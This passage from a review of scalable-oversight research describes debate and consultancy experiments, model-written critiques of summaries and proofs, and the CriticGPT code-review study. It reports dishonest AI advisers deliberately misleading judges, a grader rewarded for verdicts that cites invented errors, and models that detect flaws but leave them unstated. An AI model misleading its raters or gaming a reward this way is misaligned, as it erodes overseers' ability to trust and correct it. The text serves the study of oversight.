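In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as misleading. Judges who reported reading the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no difference to accuracy. Judges also tended to choose the answer with more supporting material. When they could see the arguments, each extra snippet raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about four percentage points.

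### Better judges, more time and a reply

In the group's next study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers read the existing arguments and wrote a counter-argument to each one. The researchers chose 32 judges from 144 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot.

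These 16 judges had five minutes for each judgement and could consult the story throughout. The researchers set the limit based on how long the same people took in the pilot, which had no time limit on reading. The median judge in the pilot spent 73 seconds on the opening arguments and snippets, and later 117 seconds checking the story, so five minutes was enough for most of them to do both.

A judge answered once after seeing the opening material and again after seeing the replies. The answer was a position on a seven-point slider, with certainty at either end and abstention in the middle. Under the first set of bonuses, abstaining earned 15 cents. The most cautious answer earned 30 cents if it was right and cost 5 cents if it was wrong, so a judge with probability $p$ of being right did better by answering when

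$$0.30p - 0.05(1-p) > 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.57$$

The paper rounds this threshold to 60%. A fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive. The researchers then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and the penalty for a cautious wrong answer to 17 cents. By the same calculation, answering now paid better than abstaining only if the judge was more than about 71% likely to be right. The paper gives this threshold as 75%.

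The table gives the results after the opening arguments. Every judge saw the story and the snippets.

| Bonus rule | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if about 60% sure | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Answer if about 60% sure | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Answer if about 75% sure | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Answer if about 75% sure | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

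The replies changed little. After reading them, judges under the first rule were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the snippets. Under the stricter rule, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but in every comparison the judges who read the arguments did worse. The method still did not work, even with better judges who had more than three times as long.

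### A question about an alien ship

One question that Parrish and colleagues picked at random is about the main concern of an alien ship that has carried off a group of people. The correct option is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master, and the incorrect option replaces the master with the bounty hunters pursuing them.

The writer defending the correct answer quotes the machine begging a passenger called Kane not to hurt himself, saying its masters will be displeased. The writer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opponent points out that the machine says "masters" in the plural, and suggests that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. So far the judge has two interpretations of the same quotation, one of which is far-fetched.

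In the replies, the opponent calls the ship a trap and quotes a line about rabbits in a snare. The writer on the correct side nearly settles the matter by quoting the machine's own explanation: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

But judges who weren't shown the arguments saw that quotation too, because both groups saw the snippets from the replies. The argument around it could therefore add little. A judge who doubted that there were bounty hunters could also look for them in the story.

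For some questions, no sentence in the story settled the answer. One, from the 90-second study, was about what showed the humility of a space pilot named Si Pond. The correct answer is that he didn't realize people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity, and the incorrect one is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. A writer could make a fair case for either. When the researchers reread a sample of the arguments from the two-turn study, they found that questions of interpretation really were somewhat debatable, with one answer merely better than the other. Arguments can't reliably lead a judge to the right answer on questions that are partly a matter of taste.

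### Why the arguments did not help

The Mechanical Turk judges probably hurried. At full length, two arguments with the usual number of snippets come to about 2,200 characters, or roughly 400 words. Reading them takes around a minute and a half, not counting any time spent on the story, but the median judge finished in 57 seconds. The pay encouraged hurrying. A judge who was right 65% of the time earned 41 cents per question. Spending 50% longer on each question to reach 75% would have raised that to 45 cents but cut the judge's hourly earnings by more than a quarter.

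Still, time pressure doesn't explain the result. In a pilot for that study, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. Judges who took longer were no more accurate than quicker ones. The Upwork judges later had five minutes and did no better with arguments than without them.

The arguments weren't especially weak either. Pairs of researchers scored a sample from 1 to 10 according to whether they could think of a better argument, and every type averaged above 7. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for the correct answer and 7.2 for the incorrect one. If both sides argue about equally well, a judge can infer very little about who is right from the quality of their arguments.

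The first study suggested that debate might need replies, since the people who wrote its arguments had never seen the opposing one. Adding a reply made no difference, but a single reply is a weak test, because a debater who knows the exchange is about to end can make a false claim that nobody will get to answer.

That leaves the story itself, which the judges could search. The group followed this up in 2023 by taking the story away.

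### Hiding the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used 19 people as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. The debaters could read the whole story. The judge saw only what they wrote and the quotations they chose, which software checked against the text. Each debater had 750 characters per round, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

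Judges were paid by the hour, with a leaderboard for motivation. A judge who gave probability $p$ to the correct answer after asking for $t$ extra rounds scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

A judge who gives both answers 50% at the start scores −1. Ending at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.32, and ending at 95% on the wrong one scores about −4.3. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily and also subtracts a little for each extra round.

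The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. They had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model has learned to defend whatever it says and the rater can't tell when it is wrong.

With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. The evidence for the difference is modest (p = 0.04), and with 154 debates and 96 consultancies the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. By the researchers' scoring rule, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancy. The judges in consultancy would have scored better by declaring 50% and stopping at once.

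When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

Models soon got better at arguing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second prompt selected the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 human judges from Pareto, a platform for hiring annotators, and kept 21. To avoid using the answer key in this selection, they chose judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. After training, judges got no feedback on whether they were right.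 The main test covered 47 questions and 953 judgements.

| What the judge had | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Khan and colleagues, human judges | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Not measured | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | About 92.5% (estimate) | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

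Debate worked in this setting, and human judges came close to the estimated accuracy of people who had read the text. Accuracy rose further, to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues added up the confidence of up to six judges per debate.

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why the 2022 design could have missed a benefit. Debaters in 2022 never had to defend a claim for long, whereas in 2023 another round was always possible, which discouraged lying. Judges in 2022 couldn't ask questions. And they may have learned as much from 90 seconds with the story as from the arguments, and so paid little attention to the arguments.

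The 2024 results count against the first two reasons. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, and human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The judge's access to the story is the best remaining explanation, although none of these studies showed the same debates to judges with and without the text.

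### What the opponent contributes

The later results also look better because they came from a different comparison. In 2022, the judges who saw no arguments still had the quoted snippets, so the experiments measured what the arguments added to them. The later studies compared debate with no help, or with one adviser who might be hiding something, so the benefit they measured for debate included the benefit of the quotations.

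Khan and colleagues tested arguments and quotations separately and together, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote, because any free text helped the dishonest side. The 2022 studies had found the same pattern, but this time the story was hidden and a model was judging. The researchers still kept the arguments because they considered that format more natural for people. They didn't repeat the test with human judges, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

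An opponent who has read the story is still useful, because they have a strong incentive to find the quotations that a dishonest adviser leaves out. In consultancy, Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the judges' mistakes to a dishonest adviser who never revealed the key evidence, and Khan and colleagues traced 74% to the same cause. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the adviser is withholding it. WebGPT's raters had the same problem with selective quotations.

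When judges chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had often presented the evidence poorly. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the mistakes. In the human debates of 2023, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistakes. Judges contributed too, by stopping after a single round in a quarter of the mistakes, before either side could answer the other.

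If the honest debater is often the weak point, better debaters should make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that the model judge was right more often as debaters became more persuasive, but wrong more often as consultants did. This may be the paper's most encouraging result for training, because training on a judge's decisions pushes a model to be persuasive whether or not it is honest. But the models had already been trained in ways that favoured honesty, and software checked every quotation against the story. The researchers note that without that check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

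### When nothing is hidden

A rater who lacks knowledge has a different problem from a judge who has not seen the text, because an expert's explanation may be no easier for the rater to judge than the original answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models in place of human judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from that model down to the much smaller Gemma 7B. The nine tasks included QuALITY, mathematics, logic puzzles and the specialist science questions of GPQA.

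Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. Against the simpler alternative of letting the judge answer alone, the result depended on whether the researchers had hidden anything:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, no article to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
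| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Whenever there was an article, every judge, even a weak model, did best by reading it instead of relying on two debaters. A laboratory should therefore give its raters the document and enough time to read it if it can, and use debate when it can't, such as when the evidence is too long to read.

The researchers also looked at 12 logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made an error of logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge failed to act on it. Debate therefore still depends on the judge's ability to recognize a mistake when a debater points it out.

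Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because its adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In another version, Kenton and colleagues let the model argue for the answer it believed, which is closer to how Bowman's participants used their assistant. On tasks with a hidden article, the model chose the correct answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. Judges were more accurate with this single adviser than in the matching form of debate.

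When the model was the lone adviser, judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. The better method depends on whether the goal is accurate labels today or a training signal that doesn't reinforce the model's errors.

Later work supports the view that the gap between debater and judge matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a very large gap also causes problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given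 difference in skill, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Raters may have strong prior opinions about vaccines, which they don't have about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people from Prolific to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. Two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with reference sources, debated each claim over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

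Carro and colleagues ran the newest of these experiments, with 507 people from Prolific across five conditions and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one, the judge decides whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer. No text was hidden from the judges, and each of them saw just one debate or consultancy.

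| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The 15.2-point gain that the paper's abstract reports for mainstream judges is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. About half of that difference arose because consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser, lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Among sceptical judges the difference between debate and consultancy was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

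The single consultant mainly harmed judges who started with the correct answer. When the consultant argued against that answer, these judges ended up correct only 49% of the time, so they would have done better without help.

The 2026 gain is larger but starts from lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Its percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but with so few people, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Debate evidently weakened false beliefs, but there is less evidence that it led people to true ones.

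These judges fell far short of the 88% accuracy that people reached on hidden stories. They had only short statements from two fluent models, without verified quotations. Their position was closer to that of a rater who lacks knowledge, but the comparison is rough because the questions, judges and debaters also differed.

Neither study included a group that only looked the claims up, as Jain and colleagues' raters had done, so the results can't show whether debate is a better use of a rater's time than searching. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, long enough for a fair amount of searching.

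Debate helped models less reliably than it helped people in the 2026 experiment. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Among people, the best results came from combining several people's judgments. When Carro and colleagues grouped their participants' answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. In a separate condition, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

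## Model-written critiques of summaries

In the debates about hidden stories, the opponent helped mainly by finding evidence that a dishonest adviser would have withheld. A model can give raters some of that help without a debate by listing what is wrong with an answer. Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019 that raters describe a summary's problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to write such critiques and tested whether people found more flaws when they could see them.

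### One model for every step

The basic task was to read a passage and summarize what it says about one topic. In one example, the passage is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. Its last words reveal that he is "Minecraft Steve", a character in a video game. The question asks about the story's setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. Four more tasks follow from that answer:

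1. Decide whether the answer has a flaw. (It does.)
2. Write a critique. This one points out that the answer should mention the video game.
3. Decide whether the critique is helpful. (It is.)
4. Revise the answer, which now describes a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft.

The researchers trained a single model on all of these tasks. For the summaries alone, contractors supplied about 31,000 judgements of whether an answer had a flaw, 15,000 critiques, 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful, and 14,000 revisions. The model learned by imitating these examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

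The same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, so the critic had the same abilities as the summarizer. A laboratory supervising its strongest model has no stronger critic to use, so it needs to know whether a model can usefully criticize its own work.

### The experiment

Saunders and colleagues tested the critiques on passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice. Raters examined each summary with or without the model's help, which made six conditions. A different rater took each condition, so nobody worked on the same passage twice.

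The raters had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could. Those with help saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, with the ones it scored as most helpful at the top. They could click a button to copy a suggestion into their own list and then edit it. They edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used.

Raters had no time limit. They were asked to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

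| | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries that raters criticized | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters found more of the planted flaws with help, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about two and a half times its standard error. Even with help, they missed more than half of the flaws.

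One misleading summary was about the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. In the honest version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police service and ministry staff. The misleading version changes "police service" to "judges". The unassisted rater missed the change and complained that the summary left out some of the two bodies' duties. The assisted rater used the model's suggestion that the ministry isn't responsible for offences by judges.

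Model-written critiques also helped raters find mistakes that nobody had planted. An honest summary of a story about a dead co-worker said the two men worked at a "court". The unassisted rater gave it full marks, while a model-written critique correctly gave the workplace as a golf course. But the assisted rater did worse on the model's own summary of that story. The unassisted rater objected that the narrator runs to the body rather than walking, whereas the assisted rater adopted only a vague suggestion about "extraneous information".

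Vague or minor objections were common, and most of the model's critiques were about omissions. Critiques that raters called minor increased the most, while critiques of major or critical flaws and of factual errors increased less.

### What the authors of misleading summaries could check

A rater who sees eight confidently worded critiques might accept some that are wrong, and counting the flaws that raters reported would make those mistakes look like progress. The researchers therefore had the contractors who wrote the misleading summaries check the raters' critiques. Each contractor had recorded the flaw they planted, so they could check whether the raters had found it. They also judged whether each of the raters' other critiques was valid.

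This is good evidence about the planted flaws, because whoever put an error into a summary knows it is there. It also suggests that raters didn't accept suggestions blindly, since the valid share of their critiques hardly changed. However, the number of invalid critiques per misleading summary rose from about 0.23 without help to 0.39 with it, based on totals of about 0.85 and 1.35 critiques, calculated by dividing the valid critiques by the valid share.

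For everything except the planted flaw, the check relies on one more contractor's opinion. That contractor may overlook the same things as the raters, or share their idea of what counts as a fault. The check also covered only the misleading summaries. Nobody knew the true flaws in the model's summaries, so some of the rise from 54% to 78% could come from raters accepting bad objections to good summaries. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

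The critic also had no incentive to mislead anyone, because it was trained only to imitate critiques written by contractors. The experiment therefore can't show how raters would cope with a critic that had been rewarded for persuading them, as WebGPT was.

### A remedy for missed details

These raters had far fewer disadvantages than those in most of the earlier experiments. They had the whole passage, were fluent in English and could contact the researchers through a shared chat. OpenAI paid them by the hour. Summarizing a short story takes no specialist knowledge, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the task as one that isn't difficult and takes people only about ten minutes to evaluate.

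Even so, unassisted raters found barely a quarter of the planted flaws. That doesn't show the limit of what careful people can do, since the flaws had been deliberately hidden and the instructions discouraged raters from reading more than they needed. The longest passages would take more than ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so some raters probably didn't read everything.

The model's critiques showed labelers where to look, and Saunders and colleagues write that the critiques helped them "to be more careful". The model was trained on critiques written by the same pool of contractors, and the researchers thought it was unlikely to raise an objection that none of those contractors would have made.

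Even raters who had found the flaw varied in how carefully they read. In one misleading summary, soldiers came for a girl's mother, when they had actually come for her father. With the model's help, a rater marked this as a critical error but then rated the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer.

A second rater might have done about as much good. If two people each find 27% of the planted flaws, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw is

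$$1 - 0.73^2 \approx 0.47$$

That estimate for two raters is close to the 45% that one rater found with the model's help. The true figure would be lower if some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

Using the model's help took much less human time than adding a second rater. In an earlier version of the experiment, raters took about 6.3 minutes whether they worked alone or with eight suggestions from the model, but they wrote an average of 0.74 critiques alone and 1.31 with the suggestions. With four suggestions, they wrote 1.06.

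The study is therefore direct evidence that critiques help people who can recognize a flaw once someone points it out, but much weaker evidence that they help people who lack the knowledge to do so. A rater who doubts that soldiers took the girl's father can check the passage, but a layperson told that a medical answer recommends the wrong dose may have no way to check. The researchers listed their easy task as a limitation and warned that the results might not carry over to harder ones.

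### Why there was no comparison test

Saunders and colleagues first tried to test whether critiques improve raters' comparisons, which would have been the natural test for RLHF. They planned to treat the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the right answer and see whether critiques helped a single rater match it.

Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that could have been noise. Raters made their comparisons faster, but measuring any gain in accuracy would have taken much more labeling, so the team switched to counting flaws.

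The standard also had a problem. If most of the five missed an error and preferred the flawed summary, a rater who noticed the error with the model's help would count as wrong.

Raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time both when judging critiques and when judging summaries, although the method assumes that a critique is easier to evaluate than the answer it criticizes. Choosing the more helpful of two valid critiques may be a matter of taste. The study leaves open whether a reward model trained on assisted comparisons would be any better.

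Supporting quotations had helped some fact-checkers, but attaching them to the critiques saved raters only a little under a minute, and the raters found no more flaws. Simply highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

### Noticing a flaw and stating it

A critique can only help if the model can describe the flaw. People can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to explain how. A model might likewise predict correctly that a summary is flawed but fail to write a criticism that anyone could check, so a rater would have to take the prediction on trust.

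Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could write summaries, tell flawed ones from sound ones, and critique them. They had the model write two summaries of the same passage and then chose one in three ways.

- For generation, they picked one at random.
- For discrimination, they kept the one that the model scored as less likely to have a flaw.
- For critique, the model wrote one critique of each summary. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

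People then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same model. Random picks win half the time by definition. A perfect chooser wins at most 75% of the time if the ordinary summary is one of the original two, because half the time it is already the better one and the result is a tie:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 0.75$$

Choosing by the model's score gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, so the model can detect some flaws that it doesn't state. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but the gap between detecting flaws and stating them stayed about the same across model sizes. Showing the judge eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved the choice, but the result still seemed worse than choosing by the model's score.

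The model's scores also distinguished honest summaries from misleading ones more accurately than a method based on its best critique did, and writing more critiques didn't eliminate the difference.

OpenAI concluded that models know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate. This is plausible, but the gap has other possible causes. The researchers point out that the score might reflect the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often had flaws, in which case the model would have no specific flaw to state. The raters who judged the chosen summaries were also the kind who missed most of the planted flaws.

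The gap also depended on the task. It appeared in a logic puzzle with known answers but was reversed for addition and for a set of reading-comprehension questions. Choosing by critique has an advantage over choosing by score because a person, or a program for these tasks, checks whether each critique is true.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The 2022 study had no reliable list of the flaws in its model's summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) supplied long pieces of reasoning in which experts had marked the errors, so researchers could compare a model's critiques with the experts' findings.

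*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics. People with doctoral-level training marked the errors in 888 proofs written by AI models. Eleven models then judged whether each proof was valid and explained why. The table shows five of the models. Its last column counts a model's rejection of a proof only if the explanation matched the experts' analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
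|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Across all eleven, asking for the right reason lowered the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points. This looks like the gap from 2022, but some of it is probably luck. GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of valid proofs, usually by treating a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. Suppose it does the same to the invalid proofs whose real flaw it fails to identify:

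$$(1 - 0.551) \times 0.211 \approx 0.095$$

That would explain about half of its 18-point gap without any unstated knowledge. Choosing between two summaries, as Saunders and colleagues did, mostly avoids this problem because a tendency to reject everything affects both equally.

Training can widen the gap if it rewards only the verdict. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward that fell as its grade moved away from the expert's. If an expert gave a proof 0 because of a missing case, the model could also give it 0, cite an algebra mistake that didn't exist, and still get the full reward. Shao and colleagues then trained a second checker to judge whether the stated problems were real, and multiplied the reward by the checker's score. The quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades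 didn't change. The size of the gain is uncertain because the same checker measured it. Still, the result shows that a model can explain its verdicts better without getting more of them right.

Kong and colleagues also got better results by rewarding explanations. In a test on 94 proofs, a model they trained this way rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3% for a model rewarded only for its verdicts.

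A critic can get better at judging answers without giving useful feedback. In *RefCritic* (2025), training on examples made critics better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their feedback hardly helped another model correct its work. The critiques often located an error without explaining how to fix it. In *Critique-RL* (2025), by contrast, rewarding critics for helpful feedback left them poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers trained that ability first.

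When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, readers can see some of the flaws that it identifies but leaves out of its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven such models requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. In 26.9% of the cases where the reasoning identified the problem, the final answer didn't mention it. In those cases, showing the rater the reasoning would be enough to reveal the flaw.

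Tests that use planted errors may overstate how well models notice errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning, but when the errors were their own, they reached the right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. The 2022 experiment differs in many ways, but its best-verified result also comes from planted flaws.

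### Critiques for experts

Models used to critique scientific papers have recently found errors that specialists had missed. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers checked 316 of the problems GPT-5 reported and confirmed 263 (83.2%). When they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, GPT-5 found 60% of them.

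Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, offered critiques from the tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. Among those who answered a survey, 11.6% at the more theoretical conference and 35.4% at the other reported a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One said they had missed an "embarrassingly simple" bug for months. The survey had 857 respondents, while the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so the respondents may not be typical.

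These authors knew their papers better than anyone and had spent far longer on them than a rater spends on a summary. Their experience fits the 2022 diagnosis, because a critique can draw attention to problems that people miss even when they have enough knowledge and time to find them.

Model critics have kept improving at finding mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that found a mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, which human experts confirmed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the papers' main conclusions survived revision.

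Model-written critiques also raise false alarms. In the two conference surveys, only 55.8% and 64.8% of authors found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. Ten readings produce about 100 issues, and someone has to go through them to find perhaps one critical issue. Their tool limits this by dividing the paper into parts and checking its own reports. It found 26 of 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers, while a single reading by the same underlying model found 16.

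An author can usually dismiss a mistaken objection, and so could the contractors of 2022, who had the passage in front of them. A reader who can't check the objection may accept it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model solved problems while another reviewed its answers. On a geometry problem, the solver correctly answered 17, but changed its answer to 7 after the reviewer objected with a confident but mistaken argument about circles.

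## Code review by paid programmers and critic models

Saunders and colleagues tested their critiques on summaries, but they did the work partly because of the risk of training models to write buggy code. In 2022, OpenAI cited the difficulty of spotting every bug in a codebase as an example of where human ratings might fail. If raters approve programs that look right, a model can learn to write programs whose errors they consistently miss. Critiques might help because confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. A programmer who is told that a function crashes on an empty list can check by running it on an empty list.

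Two years later, OpenAI tested this idea with people who program for a living.

### CriticGPT

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline tasks, but declined only 4%, mostly because a task was broken or not in English.

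The researchers needed programs with known bugs, so they paid contractors to add subtle mistakes to ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors also ran a critic model on the altered code, to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. A second set of programs contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had already caught during ordinary rating. These were easier to spot and usually less serious.

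CriticGPT was trained with RLHF. Contractors planted a bug in a program, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques mentioned it. On code without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

In the evaluation, contractors who could see a description of the known bug compared critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. CriticGPT and even ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The table gives the results for ChatGPT's own mistakes, including those for contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

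| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints | Preferred to a critique by a contractor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, so the 62.8% preference rate on the second set is probably a better guide to how it handles ordinary errors. That rate may be a little low, though, because a person had already noticed every mistake in that set.

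McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why contractors missed so much. They thought the main reason was that contractors working alone made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of some bugs. They were sure that some people could outperform the models, but they had tested the experienced contractors OpenAI actually used.

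One result differs from that of the summarization study, in which models could detect flaws that they didn't state. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether someone had altered a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such classifiers are a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

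### More bugs or fewer false alarms

One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", which would also let through a file in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also flagged the function's opening files only for reading as a possible vulnerability, though this was a minor point.

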